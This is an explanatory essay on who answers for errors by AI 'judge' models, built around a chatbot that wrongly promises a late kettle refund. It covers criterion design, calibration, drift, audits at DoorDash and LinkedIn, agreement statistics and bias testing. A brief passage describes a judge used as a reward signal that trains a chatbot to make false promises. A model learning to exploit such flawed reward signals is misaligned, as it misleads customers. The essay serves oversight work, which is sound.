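# Accountability for Automated Judges: The People Who Choose, Specify, Deploy and Monitor Them

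## The parts of an automated judge and the people behind them

An automated judge is an AI system that gives a verdict on something, such as a chatbot's reply, a student's essay, a job application, or the behavior of another AI model in training. Organizations use such systems mainly because human reading is slow and expensive. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) call expert review of AI-written medical text a bottleneck. They found 49 studies that gave some of this work to a language model, 36 of them from 2025 or 2026. Automated judges make mistakes, as human readers do. Several people have usually contributed to each mistake, often without knowing of one another's part, and it can be hard to say which of them should explain and correct it.

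### One reply and its verdict

Suppose a company's chatbot drafts 1,000 replies to customers a week, and an automated judge passes or fails each draft before it goes out. A customer asks whether she can still return a kettle she bought forty days ago. The chatbot drafts a friendly reply saying she can, but the company accepts returns only within thirty days.

The item is the draft reply together with the customer's question. The criterion is the written standard that the judge applies, along with any examples and the rule on what the judge is shown. In this company, a reply passes if it answers the question politely and agrees with company policy. The judge model is the underlying AI model, which takes the criterion and the item and produces the verdict, here a pass or a fail. The action is what the company does with the verdict. It sends a reply that passes and holds back one that fails,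 in which case a member of staff writes to the customer instead.

The kettle reply ought to fail, but the result may depend on whether the criterion supplies the returns policy. If nobody arranged for the judge model to see the policy, it has nothing to compare the promise with and will probably pass an answer that is polite and direct but wrong.

The text that tells a judge model what to assess is often quite short. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) prints the instructions used in its experiments: act as an impartial judge, consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, disregard length, reason briefly, then answer Yes or No. The instructions do not specify how much accuracy should count relative to creativity, so that weighting comes from the judge model, and another model may weigh the two differently.

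Verdicts take other forms too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives templates for scoring a response from 1 to 10 and for choosing between two responses, and describes a variant in which the judge rates a response against a reference answer. According to *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), models judging open-ended tasks commonly consider one criterion at a time and write a critique before giving a true-or-false verdict.

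The criterion and the judge model are separate choices, and an experiment can vary one while holding the other fixed. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) tested five judge models on the same items, using three versions of the criterion. Under the standard version, the judge had to choose the better response; under the strict version, any material error was grounds for rejection; under the third, the judge had to check factual support and compliance with instructions before choosing. There were six conditions in all, so each item received thirty verdicts across the five models. A company normally sees one verdict per item, from one pairing of model and criterion, so it cannot tell from that verdict whether the model or the criterion produced an error.

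At the company with the kettle, an engineer chose the judge model, which an outside supplier provides and can change. A product manager wrote the criterion. The head of operations decided to hold back replies that fail, and an analyst watches the weekly results.

### Three kinds of judge

The company's judge is a general-purpose language model that receives its criterion as text in a prompt, so anyone with access to that text can change the standard in a minute. Most judges in the medical literature are also general-purpose models. Li and colleagues count 43 studies out of 49 that used models with no medical specialization.

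Developers train some scoring engines on work that people have already marked, such as essays graded by teachers. The engine's standard comes from those grades more than from any written instruction, so to change it, the developers generally need to collect new grades and retrain the engine.

A judge that supplies a reward signal may be built in either way. Its verdicts are used as scores to train another model, making a behavior more or less likely to recur. Li and colleagues found three such studies. An error by this kind of judge affects more than the item being judged. A wrong pass on the kettle reply would otherwise mislead one customer, but when repeated as a reward, it trains the chatbot to promise refunds that the company does not give.

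### Calibration and drift

To check whether a judge's verdicts are right, people have to judge a sample of the same items independently. Their judgments are called reference labels. Calibration means measuring how the judge's verdicts differ from these labels, then adjusting the judge or the results that the company reports from it. In *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, an essay for people who build AI products, Yan recommends a labeled sample with about as many failures as passes, and warns that people must keep sampling and labeling once the judge is running.

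They must keep monitoring the judge because of drift, a change over time in the relation between its verdicts and the standard it is meant to apply. For example, the supplier may alter the model, or the company may shorten its returns period without updating the criterion. In the second case the judge gives the same verdicts as before, but some of them are now wrong.

There is little published research on how long a calibration lasts. Of the 49 medical studies, 13 involved no human experts, and none tested whether the judge stayed stable over time. This is weak evidence about daily practice, because Li and colleagues found only one judge in production use, and a researcher who runs a judge once has little reason to test it again the following year. For judges in clinical use, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends audit logs, version tracking, drift monitoring and periodic re-validation,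 all of which depend on someone doing the work.

### Causing an error, having to prevent it, and answering for it

Suppose the kettle reply passes and the customer posts her kettle back, but the warehouse refuses it. The question of who was responsible is ambiguous, because "responsible" can refer to several relations.

On the usual account, a person causes an error if it would not have happened had they acted differently. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) points out that this test shows only that the person's conduct was one causal factor among many, not whether it was the most important. The product manager who left the returns policy out of the criterion is a cause of the kettle error. The engineer very likely is too, if another model would have given a failing grade to a promise it could not verify.

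A duty is an obligation to prevent the error, and it can fall on someone who contributed little to it. Thompson gives the example of an oil company executive whose failures may have contributed less to a spill than those of the workers on the rig. If his failures were a dereliction of duty, we may still rightly cite them among the spill's most important causes. Similarly, the analyst chose neither the model nor the criterion, but if her job includes reading a sample of the replies the judge passed, and she stopped reading them in March, she has failed in a duty.

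Mark Bovens's 2007 paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on possible consequences because they distinguish being held to account from volunteering information. On his definition, a public web page showing the judge's weekly pass rate provides the transparency that accountability needs, but isn't enough for accountability because no particular forum has to scrutinize it. Accountability for automated judges should also include correcting mistakes, since the customer with the kettle wants her refund more than an explanation.

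Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, argue that any scheme of accountability must specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The accountable person need not have caused the harm. An organization or a law may designate someone for her rank, her ability to explain, or her ability to pay. A technician at the supplier whose routine update changes the verdicts, on the other hand, may owe the company's customers no explanation. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, thinks that the people who contribute to an outcome should, as far as possible, be the same people who have to answer for it. Otherwise the people best placed to prevent a failure have little incentive to do so.

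### The problem of many hands

The main obstacle to matching the parts of an automated judge with the people behind them is the problem of many hands, a name that goes back to Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson thought that the usual responses, which rely on hierarchical or collective responsibility, distort the idea of moral responsibility. He later objected that blaming only the organization makes its members either all equally blameworthy or all excused, whatever each of them did.

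The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in her 1996 paper *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. As Cooper and colleagues recount, she found many hands at several levels: companies in which no one person makes all the decisions, teams that write separate parts of a system, programs that depend on other programs, and hardware that may be at fault. She described three other barriers to accountability. Developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability.

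The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, is a standard example. It massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports among the factors. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person, because each person's negligence might not have been fatal on its own.

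The kettle is a smaller matter, but the conversation afterwards would be similar. The product manager says that a better model would have flagged a promise it could not check. The engineer replies that the model applied the criterion it was given. The head of operations says she relied on the judge because two colleagues had assured her it was sound, the analyst says the pass rate looked normal, and the supplier says it sells a general-purpose model and never recommended it for returns. All of these statements may be true, so the problem is not just one of dishonest excuses.

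Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning makes it harder to hold people accountable in two ways. First, a company that builds on a supplier's model is using a component that many people made for general use, and applying it to a specific task. Second, developers can blame statistical error, which sounds more respectable than the old excuse of blaming bugs. They imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 percent, whose developers can describe any misclassification as expected. A judge with that accuracy would get about 60 of the company's 1,000 weekly replies wrong, and everyone involved could describe each error as expected. The kettle reply alone doesn't show that anyone was at fault. But if 40 of the 60 errors concern returns, the judge has a fault that someone could probably have found.

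Thompson believes that we give up on individuals too early. We should not accept the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because if it clears one person it clears every possible substitute in turn, and then nobody is responsible. Ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who did not foresee a particular subordinate's mistake is still not excused if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Describing the outcome narrowly also helps to identify who is responsible. "Environmental harm from the spill" may have no identifiable author, while "failure to take the usual precautions in drilling the well" may well have one. Similarly, "the chatbot misled customers" identifies nobody, but "the criterion went into use without the returns policy" identifies the product manager and whoever approved her draft.

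He concedes, though, that after a large failure the faults of individuals, even added together, often look trivial compared with the damage. He therefore proposes appointing particular people to oversee the process before the next failure, which he admits means "more hands" but "with more precisely defined responsibilities."

### Duty, information and power

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of moral responsibility share at least three conditions: a causal connection with the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. Thompson similarly argues that officials in organizations are rightly held responsible when they had "the authority and knowledge" to make changes and failed to make them. He also notes that often the people who know of a defect can't fix it, while the people who could fix it don't know about it.

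It is fair to hold someone accountable for an automated judge only if they have a defined duty concerning it, the information to perform that duty, and the power to act. The duty is necessary because several people in a company may know of a fault and be able to correct it, and each may reasonably leave it to the others.

The information has to be usable. One Therac-25 operator was so used to cryptic error messages, most of them irrelevant to patient safety, that she tended to ignore them, and she missed an overdose. An analyst who receives two hundred automatic alerts a week is in much the same position. The power to act can be limited, but it must include some step that would make a difference, such as changing the criterion or suspending the judge.

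On Thompson's view, negligent ignorance is no excuse, so the test does not reward people for staying ignorant or keeping their duties vague. A manager who appoints an analyst to monitor a judge but provides no reference labels is herself at fault. The test does not protect the company either. Thompson sees no reason why an organization should escape fines or compensation merely because no individual member deserves the blame.

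Most of the people in the example currently fail the test. The analyst sees the results but cannot change the criterion or release a reply. The head of operations can suspend the system at any time, but she sees only the number of replies held back, which would look much the same if the judge were holding back the wrong ones. The engineer can replace the model but never reads the replies. The product manager can rewrite the criterion but isn't responsible for reviewing it when company policy changes. The supplier knows when its model changes but has never seen the criterion. The head of operations would pass the test if she received a monthly sample of replies with reference labels and had a written duty to act on what it showed.

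## Writing the criterion

Holding the product manager accountable for what the criterion leaves out is fair only if she could have known what to include. She is the obvious person to answer for omissions because she can rewrite the criterion whenever she likes, but people often work out what they want from a reply by reading many replies.

### What the author decides

Suppose her first draft said only "Pass the reply if it is helpful and accurate." This names two qualities and leaves the rest to the judge model. She also has to decide where the boundary between pass and fail lies, for instance whether a reply that answers half of the customer's question is helpful enough. She has to settle borderline cases, such as whether the thirty days run from purchase or from delivery when a customer bought a kettle forty days ago but received it only twelve days ago. She chooses any examples that go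 with the criterion and decides what the judge may see. It needs the returns policy and the order record, but not, for example, a note that a colleague has already approved the draft, which might sway it.

These decisions are easier to make and to check if she replaces the two adjectives with separate questions:

1. Does the reply answer everything the customer asked?
2. Does every statement about returns, refunds and delivery agree with the attached policy and the order record?
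3. If the policy does not settle the matter, does the reply leave the decision to a member of staff? (If the policy does settle it, answer yes.)
4. Is the reply polite?

A reply passes only if all four answers are yes. Under "helpful and accurate," a judge model without access to the returns policy would probably pass the draft "Of course! Forty days is no problem. Send the kettle back and we'll refund you in full." Under the new criterion, only the second answer is no, so the reply fails and the member of staff who takes over can see what needs correcting.

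Attaching the policy may help more here than splitting the question. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, with human raters. ("Rubric" is the usual word in this literature for a written criterion.) When the researchers gave GPT-4o examples and context and had it judge each aspect of a student essay in a separate request, its agreement with the human raters rose on every aspect. Splitting alone was less reliable. On a task about following instructions, GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human raters was 0.536 when it gave one overall score. The correlation fell to 0.464 when the model answered yes-or-no questions one at a time, and to 0.167 when it answered them all in one request, where it was strongly biased towards yes. Huynh and colleagues suspect that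 part of the loss comes from counting every yes equally. The product manager's all-or-nothing rule has a similar weakness, because a slightly curt reply fails just as a false promise does.

More detailed instructions tend to keep verdicts steadier when the wording of the prompt changes, according to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026). But readers can still misunderstand a question. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating a chatbot's answers confused correctness with depth, and they kept mixing them up in a second round, when the researchers presented the criteria only as questions.

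### Criteria drift

An author notices a problem like the delivery date when a case turns up. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine practitioners who had built products with language models. A model had picked out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each entity. The participants had up to forty minutes to assemble a set of automatic checks on this output, thinking aloud as they worked. The researchers' tool, EvalGen, suggested criteria and turned them into checks, which were either short programs or prompts for a judge model. The participants marked individual outputs good or bad, and EvalGen then selected the checks that best matched their marks.

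Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while they graded. They wanted to add a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided after seeing more outputs that it was enough if most of the entities were proper nouns. One of these two also twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks. Participants also disagreed about what a rule against hashtags meant. One wanted "#Nike" left out, while another would accept "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, which suited only the second.

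People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them define the criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting their standards to how one model behaved, and a new model would behave differently. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they see more of the class's work. The comparison is plausible, but a study of nine people working for forty minutes can't establish it. The study gives good reason to distrust a first draft of the criteria, but much less evidence about criteria that have been revised many times.

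A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), found that participants also refined and added criteria once they had seen outputs, while some of their earlier concerns faded. The study leaves open whether their standards had changed or they were reacting to the particular outputs in front of them. Similarly, if the product manager reads twenty drafts about kettles and adds a rule about kettles, she may have learned something about her standard or only about that week's mail. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) handled a related problem by having people rate the same control ideas in two waves, then using the change in those ratings to correct their later ratings of new ideas.

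Models can revise a criterion, but their revisions may not bring judges closer to human experts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judge models from three suppliers. They found the clauses of a criterion on which the judges disagreed most and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them without consulting any human labels. On one of three datasets, a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed with one another noticeably more, but their agreement with human experts showed no detectable change. On the other two, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard that Han and Kim had set in advance. The clearer text helped the judges converge, at least on the summaries, but the procedure gave the rewriting model no information about what the people behind the criterion wanted.

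Whoever writes a criterion should try it on some replies before approving it. She should revise it after the first batch, and again whenever the chatbot, the company's policy or the customers' questions change. This duty to revise also affects how much we can blame her for an omission. Overlooking the delivery date may be excusable in January, but not in June, after forty customers have complained about it.

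### The audit at DoorDash

Checking the work of the people who apply a criterion also reveals gaps in it. DoorDash, an American food-delivery company, wanted to know whether its search engine gave good results for requests such as "cozy date night dinner." Human annotators rated each restaurant's relevance to each search as 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Miao and Song (2026) recount in *LLM-as-a-Judge* that engineers trained a model on these ratings and found that it could barely tell relevant results from irrelevant ones. They suspected the ratings, so they had OpenAI's o3-mini judge the same pairs of search and restaurant. Staff from several departments then reviewed 35 cases by hand and decided that the human rating was wrong in 19 of them.

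The 54 percent figure cannot be read as the human raters' overall error rate, because Miao and Song do not say how the team chose the 35 cases. If it favored cases where the raters and the model disagreed, errors would be overrepresented. The team also examined 6,824 judgments. As one would expect, disagreement was fairly low for clearly relevant results and above 30 percent for the ratings "mostly relevant," "partially relevant" and "irrelevant."

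Some of the raters' errors were oversights. One rater gave a pizza restaurant half marks for "baked wings," although its menu offered oven-roasted ones. Other ratings were not clearly errors. Raters judged a vegan restaurant selling burgers and fries fully relevant to "healthy vegan," but nobody had told them what "healthy" meant. Raters were asked how relevant a restaurant was without a definition of relevance, so each had to decide alone how to weigh health against price or speed. Miao and Song call this a mismatch between rubric and intent. The intent seems to have been known mainly to the product managers who later ruled on the disputed cases.

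Product managers, operations staff and engineers then rewrote the criterion together. For "healthy cheap tacos," the judge now has to determine whether the restaurant serves tacos or a close equivalent, whether it has items under $12, and whether it offers health-conscious options. Human annotators answered the same kind of question for a representative set of searches, and the team used the agreed answers to test the judge. Miao and Song report that the gap between the judge and the annotators narrowed significantly, but they give no figure, so it is hard to tell how much the rewriting helped.

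The new criterion soon needed revising as well. When a customer asked for something new, the judge approved restaurants she already ordered from often, because the cuisine matched her profile, so the team added a question of novelty. Another discovery cast doubt on part of the audit. For a search containing the word "best," a rater had given full marks to a restaurant with an average rating of 4.69, and the team counted this against the rater because the written threshold was 4.7. It later noticed that the app rounds 4.69 up to 4.7, so customers saw a restaurant that met the threshold. (The rater was still too generous, since the customer wanted a burger and the menu was mostly bowls.)

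### LinkedIn's policy, precedents and judge

LinkedIn does this kind of revision routinely. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system LinkedIn uses to judge the results of searches for jobs and people. SAGE consists of a written policy, a file of decided cases called the precedent, and a judge model.

The product team starts with the policy, which defines grades from 0 to 4 for each attribute of a result, such as its location, and how to combine them. In one case, a search for an administrative assistant's job in New York returned a posting for a mail handler, headed "NYC," whose description required a move to Florida. The judge gave it 0 for location, 1 for role and 0 overall. Next, experts on the product team grade a few hundred representative examples, which become the precedent. The judge model, at first OpenAI's o3, then grades the same examples and gives its reasoning,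 and the team investigates any grades that differ from the experts'.

Experts flag any case where the policy forces a grade they think is wrong. For example, they had been comparing job titles by their wording until they noticed that identical titles can involve quite different work, so the policy now compares responsibilities. When experts disagree with one another, the team asks whether someone has misread the policy or whether the policy is unclear. Experts disagreed about seniority, which the policy had treated only as distance between levels, although job seekers tend to rule out a step down and are more willing to accept a step up.

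When the judge's verdict differs from an expert's label, someone reads the judge's reasoning. Often the judge has found a relevant fact that the expert missed, such as a former employer listed deep in a long profile. Once an expert confirms the point, the team corrects the precedent. The team treats inconsistent verdicts as a possible sign of a bad rule. The policy once required the judge to interpret ambiguous searches in the most favorable way, because "Spencer Construction" might be a company or a man called Spencer who works in construction. The judge applied this rule inconsistently and often too generously, so the team told it to use the dominant meaning.

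Domain experts and members of the product team settle all of these disagreements in regular policy reviews, where they debate the disputed cases and write the result into the policy. Le and colleagues do not name anyone who makes the final decision when the group is divided, and they give job seekers no part in the reviews.

Over four rounds of revision on people search, the judge's agreement with the human labels rose from 0.67 to 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement. The experts agree with one another at 0.83, so Le and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that the judge matches them. Some of the improvement also came from changing the labels, since the rise from 0.67 to 0.71 came after the team corrected labels that the judge had disagreed with. Those corrections may all have been right, but the team found them by looking where the judge and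 the label differed, so they would have missed any mistake that both had made.

LinkedIn then trained a smaller model to imitate the judge at about 1/92 of the cost, with agreement of 0.73 on people search and 0.72 on job search. The smaller model now grades tens of millions of results a day. During one fault, the rate of poor matches rose by 40 percent in a week, while the usual measure based on users' clicks and applications hardly moved. Le and colleagues credit the system with a 0.25 percent rise in daily users. That increase suggests the policy is good for LinkedIn's business, but it doesn't show whether the experts are right about what makes a job suitable.

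### When the error belongs to someone else

The engineer in the kettle example said that the model had merely applied the criterion. This is a reasonable objection to blaming the model. If a judge faithfully applies a bad criterion, a better model will produce the same wrong verdicts, perhaps more reliably. The person who wrote the criterion is responsible for the error, as is whoever approved her draft.

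But the judge may not have applied the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations, each with a chatbot's response and a criterion, and had a model rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite. A judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict. The judge they tested, Qwen2.5-7B, did so in 16.8 percent of cases for one chatbot's responses and 32.2 percent for another's. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and stronger models may do much better. Some of the rewritten criteria may also not have been true opposites, since a response that mentions no dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives a wrong dose." Even so, the result is bad enough that an engineer who relies on the objection should first show that his own judge responds to changes in its criterion.

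A fairly simple way to separate the two faults is to give the criterion, the item and everything else the judge saw to a careful person who doesn't know what the author had in mind. If she reaches the same wrong verdict, the fault probably lies in the criterion or the material supplied with it. If she gets it right, the model is the most likely cause, and the person who chose or tested it should explain the error. Several of the judge's apparent failures at DoorDash came from missing material. For "tacos under $20," it approved a restaurant with one $12 taco and twenty main courses at $25, and the remedy was to supply the price of each item.

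A sound criterion can be used for the wrong job. The product manager wrote the criterion for a chatbot that answers routine questions, and nobody tested it on anything else. Suppose the head of operations then has the judge score emails that staff write to customers whose appliances have caught fire. A kind email that goes beyond the returns policy now fails, and its author loses a bonus. The head of operations is responsible for this error if she could have found out what the criterion was for. The product manager shares the blame if she labeled the criterion "reply quality" and said no more, or if she hears about the new use and keeps quiet.

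Such borrowing is common. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLJ Cards* that researchers frequently assume earlier studies have validated a judge, and use it in a new setting without testing it again. They propose 45 questions for anyone who builds or uses a judge, including how the author selected and validated the criteria, what the criteria miss, and whether anyone has validated them in the present context. They drew the questions from existing research and did not test whether answering them leads to better judges. But written answers would at least warn the next user about gaps in the criteria or their validation, and make it harder for her to claim she didn't know.

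A criterion can also become wrong even if nobody misuses it, for example when the company shortens its returns period. The product manager should then have a duty to revise the criterion, and whoever changes the returns policy should have a duty to tell her.

### The record

Six months later, few people will remember which wording was in force when the kettle reply passed, or why it changed. The company therefore needs a record of each version of the criterion, with its author, its date, the reason for the change and the cases that the company has decided under it. The record should also state what the criterion is for and what the judge could see. For the company with the kettle, it might begin like this, with people's names in place of their jobs:

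| Version and date | Author and approver | Change and reason | Decided case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2 | Product manager; head of operations | "Helpful and accurate," for chatbot replies to routine questions. Judge sees the question and the reply. | None |
| 2, March 16 | Product manager; head of operations | Four yes-or-no questions. Judge also sees the returns policy and order record. Reason: a reply that promised a late refund had passed. | Bought and delivered forty days ago, refund promised: fail |
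| 3, April 20 | Product manager; head of operations | Thirty days run from delivery. Reason: staff and judge disagreed about late deliveries. | Bought forty days ago, delivered twelve days ago, refund promised: pass |

Each verdict needs to carry the version number of the criterion used to produce it. DoorDash labels its results this way so that it can compare old figures with new ones. LinkedIn learned to version its policy because a policy change could alter the scores even when the search engine had not changed, and colleagues would mistake this for a fault.

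The decided cases need as much care as the wording. Miao and Song's account contains two conflicting rulings on a café that came up in a search for "vanilla coffee" but sold vanilla milk and no vanilla coffee. In the text, the judge was correct to call the café irrelevant, but in the accompanying table the reviewers gave it full marks. Recording the ruling, the reason and the name of the person who made it would show which ruling DoorDash meant, and whom to ask if it still seemed wrong.

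## Choosing the model and testing it against human judgment

Once the product manager has a criterion that careful people can apply, the engineer needs a model that applies it as they would. To find one, he has to have every candidate model judge the same set of the company's replies under that criterion, then compare the verdicts with reference labels from people who have not seen the verdicts. The supplier's description of a model and its rank on a public benchmark can't replace this test, because neither concerns this company's replies.

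### Comparing two candidates

Suppose staff label 200 drafts, 100 of them good and 100 bad, and two models judge them all.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies passed, of 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Bad replies failed, of 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Bad replies about returns failed, of 40 | 16 | 34 |
| Other bad replies failed, of 60 | 54 | 56 |
| Agreement with staff | 80% | 80% |

Both models agree with the staff on 160 of the 200 drafts, but they tend to make different errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly good items that a judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly bad items that it fails. Model A has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, while Model B has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90. With Model A, customers receive 30 of every 100 bad replies. With Model B, they receive only 10, but staff have to rewrite 30 of every 100 good ones. The head of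 operations probably knows better than the engineer which mistake does more harm, so he should give her both figures for each model. The 80 percent agreement rate is the same for both models, so it wouldn't help her choose.

He should also break the results down by subgroup. Model A catches only 16 of the 40 bad replies about returns, but 54 of the 60 on other subjects. Forty replies is a small sample, but a gap between 40 and 90 percent is much too wide to be due to chance. For a judge of essays or job applications, the subgroups should include groups of people, such as those writing in a second language.

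If most of the bad replies in the sample are rude or garbled, almost any model will catch them, and the engineer will learn little about how the models handle borderline cases like the kettle that arrived twelve days ago. He needs enough borderline cases to report results on them separately. If he rewords the prompt until a model does well on the 200 drafts, or tries twenty models and keeps the best, part of the winner's score will be luck. He can guard against this by holding back some labeled drafts and testing the model on them after he has chosen it.

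### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the people give the same verdict. It can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. If staff rate 95 replies in a sample as good and 5 as bad, a judge that passes every reply agrees with them 95 percent of the time, but it is useless because it never stops a bad reply.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, *o*, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, *e*:

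κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Chance agreement, *e*, is how often the judge and the staff would agree if each gave verdicts at random, in their usual proportions. The staff pass 95 percent of the replies and the judge passes 100 percent, so they would both pass a reply 0.95 × 1 = 95 percent of the time and both fail one 0.05 × 0 = 0 percent of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.95, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

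Models A and B both have a kappa of 0.60 on the balanced sample, so kappa is no better than raw agreement at telling them apart. Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad replies. If Model A kept its sensitivity and specificity but judged the sample with only five bad replies, its agreement would rise from 80 to about 89 percent, while its kappa would fall from 0.60 to about 0.34. When an engineer compares kappas from two companies' samples, any difference may therefore come from the samples rather than the models.

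Other kinds of verdict need different measures of agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* pairs labels and ratings with kappa or the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely raters' scores match, and continuous scores with ordinary correlation. Ordinary correlation doesn't detect a constant difference between scores. If a judge gives every essay fifteen marks more than the human marker does, their scores still correlate perfectly.

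### Three biases to test for

Here, a judge is biased if its verdicts depend on something the criterion treats as irrelevant. Researchers seldom test for bias. Of the 49 medical studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 13 did. Three tested the effect of order, two tested whether the judge favored its own output or its own kind of model, and one tested the effect of length.

A judge's preference for its own model family could matter a lot in hiring, where applicants increasingly write with the help of the same models that may screen them. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues covering 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations. The models systematically favored applications written by a model from their own family, whatever their quality, with a bias the study put at between 67 and 82 percent, depending on the model. To test for this, the engineer can collect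 replies from chatbots of several families, hide their origin, and have people label them. A judge that scores its own family higher might be right, because those replies may be better, but it is biased if it passes a larger share of its own family's bad replies than of other families' bad replies.

A judge may also have the same gaps in knowledge as a chatbot, even if it doesn't prefer the chatbot's style. If both learned from the same inaccurate material, the judge will approve the resulting mistake. Li and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a judge from a different model family, which should help but is unlikely to be enough. They cite a comparison of more than 350 language models. When two models both got an item wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time.

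Correlated errors also limit panels of judges. If three judges were each wrong 15 percent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 6 percent of the time. Li and colleagues calculate that if the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the majority would be wrong about 11 percent of the time, at three times the cost of one judge. The 0.6 is their pessimistic assumption for models from one family, and nobody has measured the correlation on medical tasks.

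A judge that compares two replies may favor whichever comes first, which the engineer can check by swapping them. A judge that works through a list of questions may also answer differently when the questions are reordered. Dussert tested four small models, which can run on a laptop, on 49 annotated cases about regulatory requirements such as data protection. Their agreement with the annotations ranged from 51.5 to 69.1 percent, and reordering the questions lowered it by up to 25 percentage points. This was a small test of weak models, and larger ones may be less sensitive to order. But the product manager's criterion is also a list of questions, and the engineer can check it for this effect in a few minutes by shuffling them.

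Bias toward length is harder to test for, because a longer answer may really be better. In 2026 the OpRaise project, led from the University of Cambridge, compared AI marks with lecturers' marks on undergraduate psychology essays. The models tended to give higher marks to longer essays with more complex vocabulary and sentences, according to ThePrint's *Can AI grade better than professors?* The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал adds that human markers did not reward these features in the same way. An engineer can check a judge for this bias by comparing its scores on long and short items that people rated equally.

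To limit bias, Li and colleagues propose that scores should vary by less than 5 percent when the order changes, and that the correlation between score and length should stay below 0.2 among items of similar quality. They call these thresholds starting points that nobody has validated on clinical tasks. A company that adopts them should still ask whether its own use can tolerate errors of that size.

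### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose the head of operations chooses Model A because it holds back fewer good replies. In its first week, it passes 600 of 1,000 drafts. She wants to know how many of the 1,000 were good, but she can't take 600 as the answer because Model A passed some bad drafts and failed some good ones.

Call the true share of good replies *t*, the sensitivity *s* and the specificity *c*. The judge passes a share *s* of the good replies, and it wrongly passes a share 1 − *c* of the bad ones. The observed pass rate, *p*, is therefore

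*p* = *t*·*s* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives *p* = *t*(*s* + *c* − 1) + 1 − *c*, and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

With *p* = 0.60, *s* = 0.90 and *c* = 0.70, the share of good drafts is 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.50. If 500 of 1,000 drafts were good, the judge passed 450 of them and 150 of the 500 bad ones. That makes 600, which matches *p*. So half of the chatbot's drafts were bad, as were a quarter of the replies that customers received.

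The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests for disease, which face the same problem. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to automated judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and point out that the raw pass rate can be too high or too low. With Model A's error rates, it is too high when fewer than 75 percent of the replies are good and too low when more are, and at exactly 75 percent the two kinds of error cancel out. The raw rate also understates change. Since *s* + *c* − 1 is 0.60, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of good replies raises the pass rate by only six.

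Lee and colleagues also tried the correction on real verdicts. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers, and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs. The raw verdicts gave biased win rates for all six models examined. The correction used human labels on a tenth of the pairs and brought the average bias close to zero.

The correction applies only to the total. It can't identify the 150 bad replies that went out, so it doesn't help the customer who posted her kettle back.

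### The labeling budget

The 0.50 is an estimate, because the company measured *s* and *c* on only 100 good and 100 bad replies. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance. Here *n* is the number of replies judged, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of good and bad replies with reference labels:

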